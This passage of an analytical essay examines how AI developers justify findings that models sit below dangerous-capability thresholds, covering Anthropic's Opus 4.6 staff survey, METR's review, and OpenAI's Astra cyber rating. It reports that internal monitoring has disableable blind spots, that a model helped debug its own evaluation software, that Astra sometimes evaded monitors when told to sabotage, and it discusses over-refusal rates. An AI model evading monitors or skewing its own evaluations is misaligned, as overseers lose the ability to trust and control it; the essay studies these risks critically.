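| Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | Model cannot replace research staff | Less confidence than for any earlier model |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Threshold not met, risk low | Less confidence than in earlier Risk Reports |
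| Fable 5.1 system card, later in 2026 | Risk low, model "well below" human researchers | METR's testing consistent with the finding |

The conclusion stayed the same while the evidence for it became weaker, and the risk rating moved only one step. Mowshowitz could find no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium", so it is hard to know how much that step means. If Anthropic attached a probability to each rating, readers could tell how much doubt it would accept and still find that a model was below the threshold. The company's view of an earlier risk can also change, as it did when the August report revised one of the February ratings from very low to low.

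### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so it can find that a model is neither past a critical level nor safely below it. It made this finding in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had passed the alert threshold for the first cybersecurity level but not the level itself. The company said that a later version might reach the level within months and that it had accelerated its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, was also between the alert threshold and the critical level.

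An alert threshold partly settles which results would matter, because the company has decided in advance that a certain score will lead to action. Readers also learn from a reported alert that a model is near the critical level, which they wouldn't learn from a statement that it is below that level. But an alert is informative mainly the first time. Once a model has passed the alert threshold, Google DeepMind can no longer assume that its next models will stay below the critical level until the next round of tests. Later findings need direct evidence of what the model still can't do, and more frequent testing.

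### Grading the reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). He mainly objected that the companies published test results without explaining why they showed a model was safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below High without saying what score would have put it at that level. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave cut-offs for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests determined its conclusion. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' elicitation was too weak and that outsiders could not tell by how much.

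This was one critic's reading, without a scoring system that others could apply. It covered documents from early 2025, and some reports have improved since. By 2026, Anthropic was explaining some of its biology cut-offs, and OpenAI was showing how refusals affected a score. The complaint about missing explanations still applies to how companies reach one verdict from several conflicting results.

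In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach called STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer explains how each test relates to a threat, how it was built and scored, and how the testers elicited the model's ability. The developer also reports the model's results alongside those of a human or other comparison group, and explains how the results led to its conclusion. A short template helps developers follow the standard, and outsiders can use the same criteria to check whether a report has enough detail.

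The biology chapter of the GPT-6.2 system card shows why such detail is useful. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. A reader can tell from this that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and that the sample is small. OpenAI calls both this test and a second one, on inventing new methods in computational biology, "exploratory". Such tests may give early signs of unexpected abilities, but they can't show that a model is below a threshold unless the company also says what score would concern it.

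STREAM covers how developers report tests, so a developer could follow it perfectly while using a poor test. It also says little about automated research, where much of the evidence comes from a company's own operations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers more of that ground. It recommends separate analyses of how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company, the company's internal incidents, whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, and whether the company's AI agents could get away with serious harm. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assesses the substance of a finding, and says the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

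Companies can also correct their documents. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", a caution that also applies to capability tests.

### The hazards of full disclosure

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. An attacker who read a detailed account of where a model fails at making a weapon would learn which steps need other help. Test questions also lose their value once published, because later models may learn the answers in training. Bio-Probe is useful largely because its results were private.

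Anthropic's August report shows that the problem extends beyond biology. The company disclosed that its monitoring of internal AI use misses some activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not mention these. Outsiders need this information to judge the company's safety claims, but future models may read it too. Mowshowitz, who generally wants companies to disclose more, declined to explain one objection to the report in public.

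These reasons don't apply equally to everything in a report. A company can give the number of questions, the token budget, the human comparison score and the result that would have changed its conclusion without helping anyone build a weapon. More sensitive details can go to outside testers first. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and found that an early version, with the surrounding filters turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio published the finding on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

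## Claude Opus 4.6: a finding that outsiders checked

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. METR later reviewed the argument for that finding, with access to material Anthropic had not published. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged that Anthropic's Risk Report did not contain enough evidence to establish it.

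Anthropic made the finding a few weeks before it rewrote its policy. Under the old version, a model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic stressed in the system card that this was a very high bar. A model might do most of the researcher's short tasks and still fall below the threshold, because the job also requires competence over long projects.

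A second internal team criticised the capability report before Anthropic's leaders made their decision. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out this threshold with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, which its policy would have required only if the model had crossed the threshold.

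### Why the finding came to rest on a survey

Anthropic had relied on models failing its AI research tasks to rule out a crossing, but Opus 4.6 passed most of the cut-offs.

| Task | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100-fold | 190-fold at best with the standard scaffold, 427-fold with an experimental one |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
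| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |

The projects in the third row were the closest test of the threshold itself. Anthropic considered a low score on them strong evidence that a model could not do an entry-level researcher's job, while a score above the cut-off called for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 scored just above the cut-off, as did its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at 0.604.

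The last two rows still supported the finding. Anthropic estimated that passing the complex compiler tests would take a person about 40 hours, and the model fell well short. But the company concluded that the tasks as a group were saturated or nearly so, and it planned to stop using most of them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought they were still informative. He judged the model to be slightly over the threshold in some respects and somewhat short of it in others, so close to it overall but probably not past it.

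The first row shows why the finding had to include a forecast. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 was below that speed-up with the standard scaffold and far above it with the experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools might be limiting the model more than the model's own abilities were. The company therefore had to judge what Opus 4.6 could do with scaffolds that nobody had written yet, and it asked its staff.

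Another reason to be wary of the automated tests is that Anthropic, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence its own results, though it did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whose concerns Mowshowitz reported, objected that Claude models were doing so much of the evaluation. These concerns matter less for the automated-research finding than for others, because that finding depended mainly on people's judgment.

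### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It recognised that this had a drawback, since people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

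Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible with existing tools. Almost a third of the group therefore gave answers that pointed towards the model crossing the threshold.

Anthropic contacted all five. Several had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the Risk Report, published later that month, Anthropic condensed this into the statement that none of the participants believed the model "meets the threshold as defined". It left out the original answers, which were in the system card.

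It was reasonable to ask people about contradictory answers, but Anthropic asked only the five whose answers suggested the model had crossed the threshold. Suppose three people on each side had misread the question. Checking with everyone would have switched three answers in each direction, and the count of people suggesting a crossing would have stayed at five. Checking only with those five would have reduced it to two. Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up had in effect reminded people how important it was not to say yes.

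Anthropic had not decided in advance how many such answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold. It broadly expected a model past the threshold to get many of them, from most or all of its research areas. Mowshowitz asked how many it would have taken to force the company to act. Without a number, nobody outside the company can tell which survey result would have changed the finding. Peter Barnett, who had written with Thiergart about the assumptions behind such findings, called the reliance on the survey "crazy" and thought it went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. Mowshowitz agreed about the spirit of the policy but still thought Anthropic was right to release the model.

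The respondents' comments were probably better evidence than the count. They said that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week of work with ordinary ambiguity on its own, did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs, and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. An entry-level researcher has to do all of this. But several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and sometimes finished a week's entry-level work in less than a day with some guidance.

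### The terms of METR's review

METR officially began its review on 6 March, about a month after the model's release. Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document containing an internal review of the Risk Report, the survey questions, details of the follow-up and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster progress. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also had material from METR's earlier work on the sabotage report, including passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. That earlier work led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

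Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's text before publication, mainly to remove any sensitive information, and removed nothing. Because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, a power METR hopes to exclude from future agreements. If developers could suppress the reviews they disliked, the published ones would be too favourable on average. Anthropic allowed this review to appear even though it was critical. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if none had appeared.

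METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The original version covers the Risk Report as it then stood, and the updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both in May and recommended reading the original.

METR graded the reasoning behind each main claim, and the information provided for it, as sufficient or as having significant or critical issues. It recorded separately whether it agreed with the claim. These are the grades in the updated version:

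| Claim in the Risk Report | Reasoning | Information | METR's own view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
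| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, it must make its Risk Reports more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not graded | Agrees |

The absence of critical issues does not show that the report's argument was strong. METR grades a flaw critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion. A very weak argument can therefore avoid the grade if METR has other reasons to believe the conclusion, as it did here. Without those reasons, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if the answers were inadequate.

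### METR's objections

The most damaging objection was that the lowest answer people could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would all have chosen it, and so would 16 people who thought there was no chance. Anthropic was using these answers to support a claim that the risk was very low.

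Mowshowitz had made much the same point in February. In his view, a 10% chance that the model is past the threshold is enough to require the stronger safeguards, because the company is supposed to rule out a crossing, not just find it unlikely. He also doubted that many employees would believe the first model to cross the threshold had probably done so. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

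METR also doubted that the respondents could judge these probabilities well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effects on their own work. It was especially sceptical that people could say what a model might do with the best possible scaffold if they had not spent much time with it. The two speed-up figures for low-level code support this concern. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the best result, and a respondent who had never seen it might not have imagined such a gain.

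Even a perfect survey would have left another significant problem. The question was whether AI could replace a researcher, but AI might speed up research dramatically without doing so. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose the overall direction. Progress could then become much faster, with many of the dangers that worried Anthropic, even though no model had fully automated the work. This helps explain why METR was uncertain about the second claim in the table.

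The gap is more awkward because Anthropic's policy had changed between the survey and the Risk Report. Anthropic designed the survey for the old threshold, which concerned entry-level researchers. The new threshold took effect on 24 February and covers models that could either fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams or "otherwise dramatically accelerate" it. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't fully automate a top team either, so the survey was relevant to the first part. For the second part, Anthropic relied mainly on plots in the Risk Report of how quickly its models were improving. It estimated that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in this estimate and described the work as early-stage.

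The survey also contained a figure that counted against the finding. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. The new policy defined dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers thought could mean doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, the median estimate would have been right at the threshold. Anthropic clarified on 2 April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is usually a higher bar, but readers of the February report could not have known which meaning it intended. METR's doubts about self-reported effects also apply to these productivity estimates.

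METR's last significant issue with the reasoning was that Anthropic assumed, without an explicit argument, that models would automate AI research before other fields, such as weapons development. Anthropic relied on this assumption when it used AI research as an early proxy for automated research in general. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of how models and human experts perform in several fields. METR did not investigate this in depth because it lacked expertise in some of those fields.

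METR rated three other problems with the survey as minor. The first was that only 16 people responded. Even if they had been a random sample and had all answered no from the start, about 17% of the technical staff might still have disagreed. The second was that the follow-ups might have pressured people to give answers that implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but Anthropic had given it only summaries of the exchanges. The third was that the wording might have influenced the answers. People could see from the title and opening statement that the survey was about whether the model needed stronger safeguards, and the table with the key question described abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

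### The missing answer

METR had one significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence in the original version of the Risk Report. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the report still counted them among those who believed the model was below the threshold. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered and the other 15, after the follow-up, thought the chance was below 50%.

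One answer out of 16 would not have changed the finding, but the error shows how much information can be lost between a survey and a published summary. Five answers pointed to a crossing. Four of them were changed and one went missing, and the summary then reported none. The public could have learned of the five from the system card, but only someone with access to Anthropic's records could have discovered that one was missing.

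METR also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the Risk Report omitted that word. Respondents had therefore ruled out less than the report implied, since a model might fail to replace a researcher after modest improvements but succeed after major ones. METR left both points out of its updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct them.

### Right about the model, with too little evidence

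METR said that, based only on the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed largely because it had run its own tests of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and because the public had used the model for months with no credible reports that it was substantially automating any scientific field relevant to the risk.

Public use is strong evidence on this question. Many companies would like to automate their research, and many of their engineers write their own scaffolds, so together they try far more ways of using a model than its developer can. Suppose Anthropic's own evidence had left a 10% chance that the model could automate research, and that if it could, there was a 90% chance that someone would have reported it by the end of April. If no one had reported it by then, the 10% would fall to about 1%. A lack of reports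 is weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies, which may have reasons not to reveal how quickly their own research is moving. It would also be weak evidence about a threshold for weapons, because someone who used a model to plan an attack would try to hide it.

Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6. Outsiders could have run tests like METR's before release, but evidence from months of public use can come only afterwards. If the finding had been wrong, people might have discovered the mistake during those months through the harm the threshold was meant to prevent. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but does little to show that the company had good enough grounds for it in February.

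Anthropic had been open about much of this. In the system card, it said that its case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model", that the margin was unclear, and that models in the near future would probably cross it. It published the original figures of 11, 3 and 2, which outside critics needed in order to question the follow-up. It then gave METR internal documents and answered its questions. The Risk Report was less cautious in tone. In its summary, Anthropic described the model as "far from" fully automating research in key fields and rated the risk very low, without repeating that the margin might be thin.

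The company also had better evidence than it put in the Risk Report. When it examined how its staff used Claude for programming, it found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures bear directly on whether the model could replace such a researcher, and they don't depend on anyone's forecast. Anthropic described the result briefly in the system card but left it out of the Risk Report's table of evidence. It privately gave METR more detail and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this meaningful but still needed outside evidence before it could agree that the risk was very low. For future reports, it recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on different parts of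 its research.

When METR began its review in March, Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which METR said its conclusions did not apply. METR published those conclusions in May, after Opus 4.6 had been in public use for three months. Mythos Preview, the subject of the April finding, had not been in public use at all.

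## When a company cannot rule a threshold out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it found the model to be below the automated-research threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to show. A company with that much doubt can instead say that it does not know whether the model has crossed the threshold, and apply the extra safeguards anyway. This is precautionary classification, and it reverses the burden of proof. The model gets the safeguards until the company shows that it can do without them, rather than going without them until someone shows that it is dangerous enough to need them.

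Whether this precaution is worthwhile depends on what the safeguards cost. In the earlier invented example, 895 of 1,000 models had a negative test result, but 40 of those had crossed the threshold. If all 895 were safeguarded, 855 would not need it, or about 21 for each model that did. The precaution would still be worthwhile if the harm it prevented in an average crossing was more than about 22 times the cost of safeguarding one model. If better tests left only a 0.6% chance of a crossing, the harm would have to be about 170 times the cost. For a threshold that concerns thousands of deaths, the precaution might be justified in both cases, unless most crossings would never lead to an attack.

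Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI's framework has no such rule. Its closest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards before any formal decision if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. OpenAI goes further than its written policy requires when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold without being sure that it has.

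### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which no earlier Claude model had needed. Anthropic meant these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them. That next model, Claude Opus 4, later did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related proxy tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively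 differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It was still evaluating the model, and it said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

Anthropic called this step proactive, which makes it sound more voluntary than it was. The company's own rule required the protections for any model that it could not place well below the threshold. It could otherwise have held Opus 4 back until the tests were finished, but Anthropic noted that models near a threshold take longer to assess. Because the protections were ready, the company could release the model without determining whether it had reached the threshold.

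Anthropic made an ordinary below-threshold finding for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time. Sonnet 4's improvements were more modest, and Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 protections. Opus 4's release also depended on a below-threshold finding, but at the next level up, because Anthropic's policy required it to determine that any model released under ASL-3 did not need the stricter ASL-4. A company that adopts stricter protections as a precaution therefore still relies on the model lacking the capabilities that define the next threshold.

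The protections had drawbacks. The new filters sometimes blocked harmless questions and used extra computing power, an amount Anthropic called moderate. Security required more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. At first, the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A company can therefore treat a model as past a threshold and still leave some of the weapons it covers outside the new filters.

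Anthropic presented the classification as provisional, but eleven months later it was still unsure whether the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had crossed a very similar threshold, and it applied the safeguards again.

### OpenAI's High rating in biology

OpenAI also took precautions before it knew they were needed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, described the safeguards the company was adopting as its models improved. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and write research reports, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The company defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. One member of staff, quoted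 by Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections.

OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models had already been close to High. Each recent gain in ability looked small by itself, but the company believed that several such gains could together take a model across the threshold. This reasoning addresses a weakness in findings that rest on comparison with earlier models. If a company clears each model because it is only slightly better than the last, a series of accurate comparisons can end with a dangerous model that nobody has examined against the threshold itself.

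The test results could have supported rating ChatGPT agent either High or below High. It scored below the experts' consensus answers on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. It also failed the 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio had chosen because the earlier model o3 usually got them wrong. It did better on tasks that required finding and combining obscure sources. On ten such questions from a very difficult biology test, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but also that its errors could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI had placed o3 below High on similar evidence.

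*Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as an example for other developers. But a precautionary rating helps only if its safeguards exist and work. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether the security controls required for a High model were in place. The reviewer added that outsiders could hardly have checked a claim that they were, partly because the standard was vague.

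OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5's reasoning model. More than a year after the first such rating, it was still treating GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Astra had passed the warning score on three of the four tests for that level, but OpenAI thought two of the four tests might be saturated and that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion. Safeguards protect the public better, but once they are in place, a company has less reason to pay for studies that would show whether its models can help a novice make a weapon, and the public does not find out.

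### Astra, from doubt to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. It announced the conclusion the next day.

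OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

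By 18 August, many of the paused jobs had still not resumed. OpenAI had also adopted a monitoring rule that reverses the burden of proof on a much smaller scale. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Instead, it was rewriting the framework while parts of Astra's development were on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

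OpenAI drew up stricter controls for Astra and stopped only the work that did not meet them. This is defensible under the framework, since OpenAI had not yet found the model to be Critical and the required halt in development lasts only until the company has specified safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own compliance with it within the same few weeks.

The table shows how the verdict and the published evidence changed.

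| Date (2026) | OpenAI's verdict | Evidence it had published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | A mention of internal tests and expert assessments, without results |
| 1 September | Meets Critical | A perfect score on a public test of known flaws, better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recent flaws, and working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| 3 September | Meets Critical, released with safeguards | A system card with fuller results, including tests by Irregular |

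The perfect score was the weakest of these results, because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. While working on it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

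The expert-led tests matched the threshold's wording most closely. Experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Besides the browser attack described earlier, Astra found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI did not date these tests, so outsiders cannot tell which of them led it from doubt to a finding.

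Even the final verdict required judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI described complete expert-led attacks on two, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose not to use these gaps to argue that Astra was still below Critical.

OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards for weeks, so it could release Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring system could stop agents that appeared to be acting without authorisation, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. The safety argument now depended on these protections, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's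 internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

Because of the early warning, OpenAI spent 25 days working under stricter controls than it would otherwise have needed, on a model that turned out to be Critical. If it had waited for firm evidence, some of that work would have continued with weaker protection. It is hard to say how much, because the Hugging Face break-in had already led the company to tighten its security. The precaution also delayed OpenAI's largest planned training run, which did not restart until 28 August.

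### Writing the safety argument anyway

A company can also find that a model is below a threshold and still write the fuller argument required for models that cross it. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with Opus 4, which it had determined was below the automated-research threshold. Its policy required an "affirmative case" on misalignment only for models past that threshold. The case had to show that the company had reduced the danger from a model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level.

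That October, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, meaning actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company described the report as "not currently load-bearing" because its policy did not require one for this model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they wanted to find problems early and try out a review process before either became necessary. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not claiming to have reduced it to a preset level.

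The report claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. For each route, Anthropic considered how much protection came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, and the company's monitoring and security. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

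An argument of this kind can still hold after a mistake that would invalidate a simple below-threshold finding. If Opus 4 had been more capable than the tests showed, Anthropic would still have had its monitoring and its evidence about the model's goals. But these supports were not fully independent, and Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any one of them could substantially increase the risk. It also had little confidence that its sabotage tests had brought out the model's full ability.

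METR had access to the full report and to the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to rule out the threshold. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low but disputes part of the reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 might be able to pursue harmful goals without writing about them in its reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning could miss them. It still considered this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage, partly because the model's abilities were so limited. So even the broader argument relied heavily on the model being unable to do serious harm.

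Bowman and colleagues reported that the exercise led Anthropic to change how it trained models, so that their written reasoning would be more honest and easier to monitor. Anthropic also corrected many of the problems METR had raised in earlier drafts. But the work was slow. The evidence dated from 20 August or earlier, and by the time the report came out, Anthropic had released two newer models that the report did not cover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

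Anthropic later committed to writing sabotage reports for more capable models instead of relying only on a below-threshold finding. It published one for Opus 4.6, and the periodic Risk Reports introduced in February 2026 made such assessments a regular part of its policy. Exactly where a model stands relative to the threshold therefore matters less, because Anthropic has to make the argument either way. But Anthropic excluded cases in which people play the central role in causing harm, so a sabotage report cannot replace a finding about weapons or hacking. Anthropic also wrote the pilot report when little depended on it. A company may find it harder to be as frank about weak evidence when the release of a valuable model depends on the report.

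### Safeguards that are ready and safeguards that are not

Precaution is much easier for a company that already has the safeguards, so companies may admit doubt when doing so requires little of them and find that a model is below the threshold when admitting doubt would require a lot. Four decisions allow a rough check of whether this happens.

| Model and threshold | The company's doubt | Safeguards for that level | Decision |
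| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons (May 2025) | Could not rule out the need for them | Ready | Safeguards applied |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology (July 2025) | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Ready | Safeguards applied |
| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons (June 2026) | A much less clear judgement than before | Security short of Anthropic's own recommendation | Model found to be below the threshold |
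| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity (August 2026) | Could not rule out a crossing | Incomplete | Some work paused until it met new controls |

The first three cases fit the suspicion, but Astra is a strong counterexample because OpenAI admitted its doubt despite considerable drawbacks for the company. Four cases are too few to settle the matter. Companies also start building safeguards when they see a threshold approaching, so they would tend to have safeguards by the time they can't rule the threshold out, even if every decision were honest. The hardest test would be AI self-improvement, where OpenAI might have to halt a model's development if it could not rule out a Critical rating.

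Needless safeguards also deprive users of useful answers. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra with its biological safeguards on answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while it refused more of the harmful ones. If Astra could not in fact help a novice make a weapon, biologists whose harmless requests were refused lost useful answers with no gain in safety. The restrictions on cybersecurity were much tighter. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a trial attack to check whether a flaw was real, compared with 92% for defenders with special access. OpenAI had concluded that the cybersecurity danger was real, but a precautionary rating with the same safeguards would have restricted everyone without special access just as much.

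### What counts as ruled out

The companies have variously said that they lacked definitive evidence, that a model had not been shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold, or that they could not rule out a crossing. None of them gave a probability. A 5% chance of a crossing and a 40% chance would fit any of these descriptions, so outsiders cannot tell how much doubt triggers the safeguards, or whether the amount is the same from one model to the next.

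OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much discretion this leaves. OpenAI found that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, treated it as High in biology, and stated without qualification that it did not reach High for self-improvement. On one self-improvement test, Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. This was below the warning score, and OpenAI did not take the precaution of treating the model as High. Eleven weeks later, it rated the next Astra model High.

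The company also concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology, because the model stayed below the warning scores on all four current tests. OpenAI called these scores preliminary and wrote that three of them had been difficult to set. It had relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The conclusion may well be right, since Astra was far below some of the scores. But if the scores are uncertain, staying below them is weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold.

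Under precautionary classification, a company must show that a model does not need safeguards, but at both OpenAI and Anthropic the company's own leaders judge whether it has done so.

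## Who reviews the finding under company policies and under law

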